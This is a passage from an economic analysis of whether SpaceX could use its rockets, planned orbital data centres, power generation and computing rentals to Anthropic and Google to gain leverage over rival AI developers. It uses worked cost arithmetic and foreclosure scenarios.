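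There is therefore no known case of SpaceX refusing a launch, and one delay with an innocent explanation that outsiders cannot check. SpaceX has been less accommodating outside its launch business. It opposed Amazon's request for more time to roll out its satellites, according to *FCC Grants Amazon Leo a Lifeline on Satellite Rollout*, though the FCC waived the deadline anyway.

### Rival rockets and the end of the Falcon 9

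Amazon has bought launches on nearly every large Western rocket, so its orders are a good guide to what a satellite company can buy instead of a Falcon 9. The table starts with the launches listed in Amazon's FCC filing, as quoted in Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX*, and adds later orders and flights.

| Rocket | Company | State in early December 2026 | Bought by Amazon | Flown successfully for Amazon |
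|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | SpaceX | Flying | 13 | 3 |
| Ariane 6 | Arianespace | Flying | 24 | 4 |
| Atlas V | United Launch Alliance | Close to retirement | 9 | 9 (one carried two prototypes) |
| Vulcan | United Launch Alliance | Out of service after a failure on 15 November | 38 | 0 |
| New Glenn | Blue Origin | Grounded since an explosion in May | 144 | 0 |

Vulcan lost 40 Amazon satellites on its first flight for the company. Canales (2026) concluded in *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation by 2029* that the launches Amazon had booked on other rockets could not carry the rest of its first 3,232 satellites by the FCC's final deadline in July 2029, even if every launch flew on time. New Glenn's explosion also disabled its only working launch pad, and Blue Origin expects to fly again in early 2027. Ariane 6 is the only rival flying reliably,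 but Arianespace cannot easily raise its launch rate. Rojas (2026) reported in *Arianespace launches 36 Amazon satellites after Vulcan failure* that the rocket's flight on 24 November was its tenth success in a row and brought its total to 136 Amazon satellites in under ten months.

On 3 December Amazon (2026) announced an order for 120 more launches on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, enough for over 5,000 satellites. Quilty Space analysts valued the order at more than $10 billion, according to 许. An order that size gives Blue Origin a reason to build rockets and launch pads, so SpaceX's dominance may be encouraging competition that could eventually weaken it. But the flights don't begin until 2029, and 70 of them are on a larger version of New Glenn that has never flown.

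Falcon 9 launches are becoming harder to buy. Dominik (2026) reported in *A New Era for Space Launch?* that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings beyond the end of 2028 because it wants to move its business to Starship. In September, industry executives told Foust (2026, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*) that a commercial customer could in effect no longer buy a launch for any date.

The policy could hurt SpaceX's competitors more than its other customers, even though it applies to both and replacing an old rocket with a better one is ordinary business. Starlink has the first places on Starship, and a satellite built for one rocket may not suit another. Politico noted that many American military satellites do not fit Starship. AST SpaceMobile, which connects ordinary phones to satellites as Starlink does, has outlined its own rocket, Blacklift, according to SatNews' *ULA Vulcan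 Centaur Suffers Anomaly During Return to Flight* (2026). If the rocket goes ahead, it would be a case of a company having to enter a second layer, launch, to compete in satellite communications.

### How a data centre in orbit would work

So far this leverage concerns satellite internet. SpaceX's rockets would give it power over AI only if developers needed to put computing capacity in orbit. The FCC licensed Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data-centre satellites, in November 2026. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reported a plan to launch the first satellite, with Nvidia chips, in late 2027.

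Each satellite would make its own electricity. In a Sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or air in the way. SpaceX says such panels can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. A panel that converts a quarter of it yields about 340 watts per square metre, so 100 kilowatts of computing needs about 300 square metres of panel, slightly more than the area of a tennis court.

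Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away. It can only radiate it. The heat that a surface gives off per square metre is

ε × σ × T⁴,

where ε is how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At 60°C this comes to about 630 watts. A flat radiator gives off heat from both sides, so 100 kilowatts needs a panel of about 80 square metres. At 20°C the panel would have to be about 130 square metres. A hotter radiator is therefore smaller and lighter, but the chips have to run hotter too. These figures ignore the heat that the radiator picks up from the Sun and the Earth, which makes the real panel larger.

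Radiation in space includes fast particles that can change stored data or permanently damage a chip. Shielding adds weight, so designers supplement it with error-checking software and spare parts.

Repair is harder still, because no technician can replace a broken chip in orbit. SpaceX plans to test its hardware heavily on the ground, so that weak parts fail before launch, and to shift work from broken satellites to healthy ones. Shifting work keeps the service running but doesn't restore the lost capacity. If 5 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, a satellite would have 77 per cent of its chips working after five years, whereas a data centre on the ground would have replaced the failed ones.

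Data would travel between satellites by laser and reach the ground through Starlink. This setup suits answering users' questions better than training new models. A question and its answer contain little data, and one satellite could handle both. Training a large model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which is much harder across satellites kilometres apart. SpaceX's own example of suitable work is running models for users.

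### The arithmetic of 100 gigawatts

SpaceX's goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. Its prospectus assumes satellites that carry 100 kilowatts for each tonne of their weight:

100,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 100 kilowatts per tonne = 1,000,000 tonnes.

The current version of Starship is meant to carry 100 tonnes, so launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or about 27 a day. A later version that carried 200 tonnes would need 5,000 flights a year. These figures are consistent with the prospectus, which refers to "thousands of launches per year", but they are far beyond anything SpaceX has done. It had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in its whole history up to March 2026.

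In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counted about 145 Starship launches a year that American authorities have approved or cleared. If each carried 100 tonnes of data-centre satellites, they would add 1.45 gigawatts a year. SpaceX's Colossus data centres on the ground already provide about 1 gigawatt. Starship had reached orbit only twice by the end of November. Its first operational payload was 26 satellites, and SpaceX eventually expects to carry up to 60 per launch.

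The figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne is ambitious. The solar panels and radiator worked out above cover about 380 square metres. At 2.6 kilograms per square metre, they would take up the whole tonne, leaving nothing for chips, shielding, engines or fuel. If the satellites produced only 50 kilowatts per tonne, the number of flights would double. Outsiders could not check the figure from SpaceX's original FCC application, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, gave neither the size nor the weight of the satellites.

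### The cost compared with the ground

At 100 kilowatts per tonne, each kilowatt of computing weighs 10 kilograms, so the cost of launching it is easy to work out.

| Launch price per kilogram | Where the price comes from | Launch cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | NASA's figure for the first Falcon 9, in 2010 | $27,000 |
| $500 | Cited in March 2026 by the chief executive of Starcloud, an orbital computing start-up | $5,000 |
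| $185 | SpaceX's target of 99 per cent below the historical average of $18,500 | $1,850 |
| $30 | Starcloud's white paper | $300 |

On the ground, a kilowatt of computing running continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $1,750 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Canales uses for comparison. If SpaceX reached its target, launching a kilowatt of computing would cost about the same, cancelling the saving on energy. Orbit would then be cheaper overall only if the satellite cost less than the building, cooling plant and grid connection it replaces, and the chips lasted as long as they do on the ground.

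In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Starcloud had claimed that an orbital data centre would cost a twentieth as much as one on the ground. Canales repeated Starcloud's calculation with 2026 launch prices and a realistic spacecraft weight, and found that the orbital data centre would cost two to four times as much. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but the launch prices in the table also suggest that computing in orbit costs more. Even Starcloud's claim depends on a launch price less than a fifth of SpaceX's own target.

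SpaceX's better argument for orbital data centres is that they could provide capacity sooner. A company that cannot get a grid connection for years might pay more for this, since expensive chips earn nothing without power. SpaceX's own record on the ground weakens the argument a little. It brought the first part of Colossus into service in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, while a new 100-megawatt data centre usually takes about two years.

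### When launch could become a bottleneck for AI

In the estimates that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. If SpaceX refused to launch a rival's data-centre satellites today, the rival would use data centres on the ground instead, at a lower cost.

Now suppose that Starship brings the cost in orbit down to $80. If Blue Origin can launch at a similar price by then, a developer that SpaceX turns away can use Blue Origin instead. If only SpaceX can launch at that price, its own AI business has a $20 advantage over its rivals. SpaceX could keep that advantage to itself, or sell launches at a price that leaves other developers barely better off than on the ground. Launch therefore becomes a bottleneck for AI only if orbit becomes competitive with the ground before other rockets can launch at a price similar to Starship's.

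Orbital computing is still years away. It needs a large fall in launch prices, light satellites, and chips that survive for years without repair. Blue Origin has asked the FCC to approve more than 51,000 data-centre satellites, according to Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC*, and it is working towards making enough rockets for over a hundred flights a year. Yet Jack C. expects New Glenn to fly less than once a month in 2027. SpaceX might well have no competitors for a few years if orbital data centres became cheap by 2030, but it would probably have some if that took until the late 2030s.

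Even a few years with Starship as the only choice could have lasting effects, because a developer has to design its satellites around a particular rocket long before launch. A developer that designed for Starship in that period might remain dependent on SpaceX after other rockets arrived. SpaceX could then demand higher prices or worse terms, unless the developer had signed a long launch contract before committing to the design.

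The cost of computing on the ground also limits what SpaceX could charge. In this example, computing on Earth costs $100, so no developer would pay more than that for orbit. If SpaceX refused to serve rivals, they would miss out on a saving, but their present costs would not rise. This limit holds only while developers can still build on the ground, which depends on whether they can get electricity.

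## Electricity supply and ownership of power plants

A power shortage hurts an AI developer mainly by delaying it, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the company's prospectus put the construction cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That is roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark, so the benchmark is about $10.8 million. SpaceX cites an estimate that construction usually makes up 30 per cent of capital cost, and chips and other computing equipment the rest. On these figures, the capital cost of a typical megawatt is about $36 million.

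Five years of electricity for that megawatt costs about $1.75 million at the price Canales used. Doubling that price would raise total cost by less than 5 per cent. But the chips and equipment cost about $25 million, and if they last five years, they lose $5 million in value each year they sit without power.

### Why data centres wait

American electricity generation grew by only 0.1 per cent a year between 2008 and 2023, according to SpaceX, so utilities and turbine makers had little reason to expand. AI developers now want single sites that use a gigawatt, about as much as 800,000 American homes. Bavto (2026) reported that Elon Musk has a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, but expects delays to leave about 15 gigawatts at the power-plant level by the end of 2027. Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has 9.9 gigawatts in operation across 245 facilities.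 The 15 and 9.9 gigawatt figures are only roughly comparable, because a power plant's capacity is larger than the computing load it serves.

A new data centre can be delayed by the wait for its own grid connection and by the wait for new power plants to connect. The data centre's connection may require new substations and power lines. In 2024 Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, told developers that large data centres might wait up to seven years. Power plants also need permission to connect. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American projects completed in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years from their request, and about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage were in the queues at the end of 2024. Developers will never build most of it, because many file speculative requests and later withdraw them.

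Generating power on site avoids both queues but leads to a third, for gas turbines. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova, a large American manufacturer, is taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Jaffe (2026) put the backlogs of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi at 69 and 35 gigawatts, bringing the three companies' total to 220 gigawatts. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the quarter and signed 20 gigawatts of new orders and reservations. At that rate of delivery, its backlog would take almost ten years to clear, so meeting the 2031 date would require considerably faster production.

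SpaceX also cites industry estimates that American demand for computing reached 62 gigawatts in 2025, against 49 gigawatts of available power. The 13-gigawatt gap must consist of projects that developers wanted but could not power. Some developers may have requested power in several places while planning to build in only one.

### Four ways to secure power

The table compares four ways of getting electricity for a large data centre.

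| Method | Case | Capacity | Expected wait | Owner of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Meta in Louisiana, served by the utility Entergy | About 2,260 MW from three new gas plants | About three years from approval to the first plants | Entergy |
| Long contract | Microsoft and the reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 MW | About three years | Constellation, a power producer |
| Generation on site | xAI in Southaven, Mississippi | At least 495 MW | Months | SpaceX owns or rents the turbines |
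| Buying a developer | Google's parent, Alphabet, and Intersect | About 10,800 MW running or in development by 2028 | Varies by project | Alphabet, for the projects in the deal |

When an AI company buys power from the grid, the utility builds and runs the plants, but the utility's other customers carry some of the risk. Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, while a gas plant can run for 30 or more. If Meta leaves when the contract ends and no other large customer replaces it, households and businesses may have to pay the remaining cost of the plants.

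A long contract can bring new power onto the grid or only change who pays for existing power. Microsoft's 20-year contract, signed in September 2024, gave Constellation a reason to restart a reactor that had closed in 2019. Amazon's contract with Talen Energy runs until 2042 and covers up to 1,920 megawatts, about three-quarters of the output of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. Meta's contract for the Clinton reactor in Illinois is an intermediate case, because the reactor was running but the state subsidy that had kept it open was due to end in 2027, when Meta's payments begin. In January 2026 Meta added agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035, partly from reactors not yet built.

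Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Intersect builds solar, battery and gas capacity next to data centres, where the risk of hold-up (one side demanding better terms after the other has invested) is greatest. Microsoft can more easily rely on a contract with Constellation for power from Three Mile Island, because the plant is connected to a large grid where Constellation could find other buyers.

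Google's purchase of Intersect takes little electricity away from competitors. Intersect's existing plants in Texas and its California business stayed with its earlier investors. Even Intersect's full 10.8 gigawatts would be less than half a per cent of the capacity in American grid-connection queues. Google may value Intersect's land, staff and places in those queues more than its generators. Another developer could no longer hire Intersect to build for it on the same terms.

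### How SpaceX built so quickly

SpaceX says it built Colossus in 122 days and Colossus II in 91 because of "complete vertical integration". It compares these times with a two-year benchmark for greenfield sites, where the developer starts with empty land, but it has converted existing industrial buildings at all its data centres. The first was a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, which xAI filled with 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

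With servers and cooling included, 100,000 of those chips need roughly 150 megawatts, but the local utility could supply only about 50 at first. Gas turbines on trailers made up most of the difference. The grid connection reached 150 megawatts in May 2025, about ten months after the cluster started. Without the turbines, most of the chips would have been idle until then.

A data centre can open only when both its building and its power supply are ready, so the time saved by reusing a building can't simply be added to the time saved by generating power on site. Suppose that a new building takes 18 months and installing the equipment takes another 4, while a grid connection takes 24 months and trailer-mounted turbines take 3. Suppose also that the turbines can't be installed without an air-pollution permit, which takes 12 months.

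| Building | Power | Opens after |
|---|---|---|
| New | Grid | 24 months |
| New | Turbines, no permit needed | 22 months |
| Reused | Grid | 24 months |
| Reused | Turbines, no permit needed | 4 months |
| Reused | Turbines, with a permit | 15 months |

In this example, reusing a building saves no time by itself, and using turbines saves only two months by itself. Doing both saves 20 months, but 11 of those months depend on not waiting for a permit.

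Whether xAI needed permits is in dispute. In Memphis, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first cluster started. By then, environmental groups had counted as many as 35 on the site. In Southaven, across the state line, xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines for Colossus II between August and December 2025. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued both companies under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. In its complaint, it alleges that at least 27 turbines had no permits and estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

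Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown ruled that they were not exempt as "mobile sources" and refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI this but held that its view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided what xAI owes, if anything.

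The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At the $5 million a year per megawatt calculated above, leaving 495 megawatts of computing idle would cost about $6.8 million a day. Even the maximum penalty might therefore be cheaper than waiting for permits. If so, a developer willing to take the legal risk would have an advantage over competitors that wait.

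Common ownership explains little of this speed. The first Colossus cluster started about 18 months before SpaceX bought xAI, and any developer with enough money could have rented turbines and bought a disused factory. Tesla also sells its Megapack batteries to other companies. At Colossus, they help steady the power when thousands of chips start or stop work together, and they supply electricity when the utility cuts grid power. Tesla otherwise has little role in the power supply, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction*, which also reports plans to spend another $2.8 billion on gas turbines.

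SpaceX may still build faster than its competitors because one management team directs the construction, the power supply and the computing. Its low construction cost is consistent with that, but reusing a building also lowers the cost. SpaceX has not built a data centre on empty land with all its permits in place, which would be a better test. It also cannot repeat the Memphis approach indefinitely, because the number of large empty factories near gas pipelines and power lines is limited.

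### Whether owning power shuts out a rival

A hypothetical region has power plants that can produce 12,500 megawatts and a peak demand of 10,000. The grid operator requires capacity 15 per cent above the peak, or 11,500 megawatts, which leaves 1,000 to spare. An AI company plans a 600-megawatt data centre, which needs 690 megawatts with the reserve, or 69 per cent of the spare capacity. A rival that wants to build another data centre of the same size would also need 690 megawatts, but only 310 would remain.

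| What the first company does | Spare generation left | Largest data centre the rival can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Buys its power from the grid | 310 MW | 270 MW |
| Buys an existing 690 MW plant and uses all its output | 310 MW | 270 MW |
| Builds a new 690 MW plant for itself | 1,000 MW | 870 MW |
| Buys an existing 690 MW plant, closes it and builds no data centre | 310 MW | 270 MW |

In the first two rows, the rival is equally badly off whether or not the first company owns a plant, because the shortage comes from the first company's demand. A company that builds its own plant leaves more of the existing electricity supply for the rival, so an authority that discouraged all ownership of power plants could make the shortage worse.

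The last row shows deliberate foreclosure. Closing the plant would cost its owner about $121 million a year if it would otherwise have run all year and earned $20 per megawatt-hour after fuel and other running costs. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $6.5 billion it would cost to build the rival's data centre at the industry benchmark, so it might not deter a large AI company. An authority would probably notice, though, because grid operators monitor plant closures. Grid operators can also often pay owners to keep plants open.

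Closing the plant would also achieve little if the rival could build in another region. A data centre that trains models can be almost anywhere with power and a fibre connection. Distance matters somewhat more for one that answers users' questions, but a few hundred kilometres add only thousandths of a second of delay. The rival would lose the time it had spent on the first site, perhaps a year or more, and would then compete as before. The first company would have to tie up spare power in every region the rival might choose to keep it out for longer.

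Spare power is already scarce in some large regions. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, D.C., fell about 6,600 megawatts short of its reserve target in its December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027. A rival in such a region needs new generation regardless of what the first company does, and it may need turbines, which manufacturers sell worldwide. A company could in principle delay others by overbuying turbines. But even if all 15 gigawatts that Musk expects came from the three large manufacturers, that would be only 7 per cent of their combined backlog. An authority worried about hoarding could compare a company's turbine reservations with the sites where it has land and gas supply.

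### What other customers pay

The clearest measured effect of data centres on electricity prices comes from PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 the following year, and then to $329 and $333, both the maximum that PJM's rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the last three auctions without existing and forecast data centres, and attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost (49 per cent) to data centres. That is about $115 a year for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

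The estimate includes data centres that developers had forecast but not yet built. If some never open, customers will still have paid to reserve power for them.

Elsewhere, growing demand has held prices down. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices. If a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, customers must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them when sales are 10 billion kilowatt-hours, but only 8.3 cents when sales are 12 billion. Higher sales lower prices in this way while the grid has spare capacity. Once it needs new plants and lines, as PJM's does, each new data centre can raise costs for all customers.

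A company with its own plant is partly protected from these increases, while competitors that buy from the grid pay them in full. This advantage is probably small, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Households and ordinary factories have more to lose from higher prices. On-site generation can also spare these customers some of the cost. Colossus, for example, is designed to buy grid power when it is available and to use its own turbines and batteries when the utility cuts supply. If the utility can rely on this, it needs fewer plants to meet peak demand.

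### Energy companies that enter AI

Some energy companies are also moving into AI. Adani, an Indian conglomerate that generates and transmits electricity, plans to invest $100 billion by 2035 in data centres powered by renewable energy. It owns half of the data-centre company AdaniConneX, which is working with Google on a large site in Visakhapatnam. Adani sells power and space to AI developers and has no leading model of its own, so it has little reason to favour one developer over another. Its customers' main concern is that, like any powerful supplier, it could charge them too much.

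Reliance has more reason to favour its own services, because it also controls Jio's mobile network and apps. It is building data centres at Jamnagar, the site of its oil refinery, and plans to run them on its own solar power. In February 2026, Reliance and Jio promised to invest 10 trillion rupees (about $110 billion) over seven years. But Reliance gets its AI models largely from Google and Meta, and those companies could rent or build data centres elsewhere in India.

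In South Korea, SK Group is building a data centre of about 100 megawatts in Ulsan with Amazon, near a gas-fired power plant that SK owns. SK's electricity supply gives it little leverage over AI developers outside the area. Its memory-chip business, SK Hynix, matters far more to them because it supplies most of the large AI chip designers.

Saudi Arabia comes closest to putting electricity and AI under one owner across a whole country. Its sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in 2025 and also owns about three-quarters of the Saudi Electricity Company, which runs the national grid. In October 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, agreed on preliminary terms to buy a significant minority stake in Humain. The fund gains when Humain wins customers, and it also controls the company that connects Humain's competitors to the grid. Developers that don't have to keep their customers'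 data inside Saudi Arabia can seek cheap Gulf power in Abu Dhabi instead, where OpenAI and its partners are building a large campus.

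## Computing capacity and the market for AI models

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. Anthropic became a customer in May 2026, and Google began paying in October. SpaceX could therefore harm a competitor by taking capacity back if the competitor could not find enough elsewhere.

### Concentration in chips, cloud services and models

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia chips provided more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's own designs supplied much of the rest. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm whose figures are commonly used, estimated that Amazon received 29 per cent of spending on cloud services in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Menlo Ventures, an investment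 firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent in 2025 on models they reach through paid interfaces, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent.

| Market | Largest shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia, over 60% | Over 3,600 |
| Cloud services, by spending | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 to about 1,560 |
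| Models, by business spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to about 2,910 |

The lower figures include only the companies named. The upper figures are based on the assumptions that no other cloud company had more than 4 per cent and that a single developer made all the remaining model sales.

All three estimates are about a year old, and none fits the question exactly. The cloud figures include ordinary storage and web hosting. Menlo's figures leave out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most popular assistant. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. Its figures make the market for models look far more concentrated than the index of about 490 that counts developers of leading models. Spending is the better guide to market power, because a developer with few paying customers does little to hold down other developers' prices.

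The market for AI models is concentrated, but its leader has still lost share. Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12 per cent. Nvidia has lost far less share, because a new chip takes years to design and customers' software has to work on it.

Open-weight models add to the competition by limiting what a developer can charge for a model that is only slightly better. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run it without paying the developer for each use. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Businesses still used open-weight models less than that gap would suggest. Menlo put their share at 11 per cent in 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier.

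Open-weight models do nothing to relieve a shortage of chips. Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops such models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). So the markets for models and chips are both concentrated, but the model market is contested and much easier to enter. Cloud services look the least concentrated of the three, but a developer that needs 100,000 chips within months has fewer sellers to choose from than the concentration index implies.

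### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, the deal had expanded to about 325,000 chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced rate for May and June 2026. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

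The deal's exit clause matters more than its total. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings. SpaceX's description of the clause in May, quoted by Willison (2026), included no initial period. Musk wrote on X that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's".

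American securities regulators then asked why SpaceX had not published the contracts. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on them, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if they ended. The reply was a legal argument about disclosure, but it also suggests that SpaceX would lose little rent by turning Anthropic away.

The two companies have since enlarged the deal more than once. Its maximum value was $84.5 billion in late September, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, and $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its prospectus in October.

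| Customer | Chips | Monthly fee | Runs until | Either side can give notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | After three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | Not disclosed | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything | 2029 | From January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | June 2029 | From 2027 (Google's right to leave) |

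Anthropic expected full delivery in December 2026. *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (IT之家, 2026) gives the Google terms, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) gives the notice period. Google pays about $8,360 a month per chip, more than twice what Anthropic paid under the June terms. Newer chips could explain much of the difference, so the two prices don't show that SpaceX favours one tenant.

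Musk says both tenants want more computing capacity. He put Anthropic's request at a further 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter. Musk has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but Google's contract is some evidence that it is. Google owns data centres and designs its own chips, and it would be unlikely to rent from a competitor if it had enough capacity of its own.

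#### Grok since the merger

SpaceX has computing capacity to rent partly because Grok does not need all of it. *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (Lange, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting to use "maybe 10%" of the company's computing to train Grok. Another reason is that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between sites and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

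Grok ranked fifth of seven AI assistants by worldwide web visits in May 2026, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and had lost share over the previous quarter, according to figures Lange cites from Momentic, a marketing firm. Web visits exclude people who use Grok inside X's app, and May was only three months after SpaceX bought xAI. Later evidence also suggests that Grok trails its competitors. On the day the Cursor purchase closed in August, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. That month he briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IT之家, citing *The New York Times*. SpaceX has also laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI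 Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

The merger has therefore not improved xAI's position in the market for AI models so far, though it may have kept xAI from shrinking. xAI's position in computing has improved a great deal.

### Whether SpaceX would gain by cutting Anthropic off

The foreclosure test compares the rent SpaceX would lose with the profit it would make on customers who left Anthropic for Grok or Cursor. The June terms are the better basis for this calculation because they specify the number of chips.

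The fee comes to about $3,850 a month for each chip, or $5.27 an hour. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for all 325,000 chips costs about $14 million a month. That leaves a margin of about $1,236 million a month before staff, maintenance and the price of the chips, which SpaceX has already bought. Three months of fees total more than four times the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI segment took in during the first quarter of 2026.

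Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Each dollar of computing therefore supported about $1.72 of sales. If Anthropic could not replace the computing it lost, it would lose about $2.15 billion of sales a month. Suppose also that SpaceX kept 80 cents of every dollar of sales it captured, since it would serve the new customers with the chips it had taken back.

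| Situation | Share of Anthropic's lost sales that SpaceX captures | Rent lost per month | Profit gained per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok stays weak, the other chips stand idle | 5% | $1,236m | $86m | −$1,150m |
| Grok grows, the other chips stand idle | 30% | $1,236m | $516m | −$720m |
| Grok stays weak, new tenants rent the other chips | 5% | $62m | $86m | +$24m |
| Grok grows, new tenants rent the other chips | 30% | $371m | $516m | +$145m |

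The shares of lost sales that SpaceX captures are assumptions. Five per cent is a guess for an assistant in fifth place, and 30 per cent would make SpaceX one of the two or three main alternatives to Anthropic. If the chips stood idle, SpaceX would have to capture 72 per cent of the lost sales to break even, which no developer with an assistant in Grok's position could expect.

The chip shortage affects whether refusing Anthropic is profitable more than Grok's growth does. When other companies are waiting for chips, SpaceX can rent to them instead, and it loses rent only on the chips it moves to its own products. Refusing Anthropic then becomes slightly profitable even with a weak Grok. But one month of empty data centres between tenants would wipe out more than four years of that gain, and the gain would also disappear if the new tenants paid 2 per cent less. With a stronger Grok, SpaceX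 would recover the rent lost in an idle month in about nine months.

The table probably overstates the case for refusing. Anthropic uses some of its computing to train future models, and losing that computing would not reduce sales immediately. Anthropic could also replace some of the lost capacity. It writes in its prospectus that computing on short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than comparable computing on multi-year contracts, so a dollar paid to SpaceX probably supports less than $1.72 of sales. If it supports less than about $1.24, refusal loses money in every row.

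Most new tenants would also be AI developers, because few other businesses need hundreds of thousands of chips. If Google took over Anthropic's chips, many of Anthropic's customers would go to Google. This would hurt Anthropic, but Grok would gain little, and most of the capacity would still serve the public.

SpaceX's conduct fits this calculation. Under the June terms, it could have given notice from about August. Instead, it agreed to supply far more capacity under terms that neither side could leave until 2027.

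#### Leverage over price

A threat to leave can be useful even if leaving would be unprofitable. SpaceX's management has claimed that new computing pays for itself in less than a year, and a rough estimate supports this. The 325,000 chips need about 490 megawatts. At $25 million per megawatt for chips and equipment and $2.7 million per megawatt for construction, they would cost about $13.6 billion, which is roughly eleven months of Anthropic's fees at the June rate. If the chips last five years, those fees are very high, and competitors with spare capacity would undercut them.

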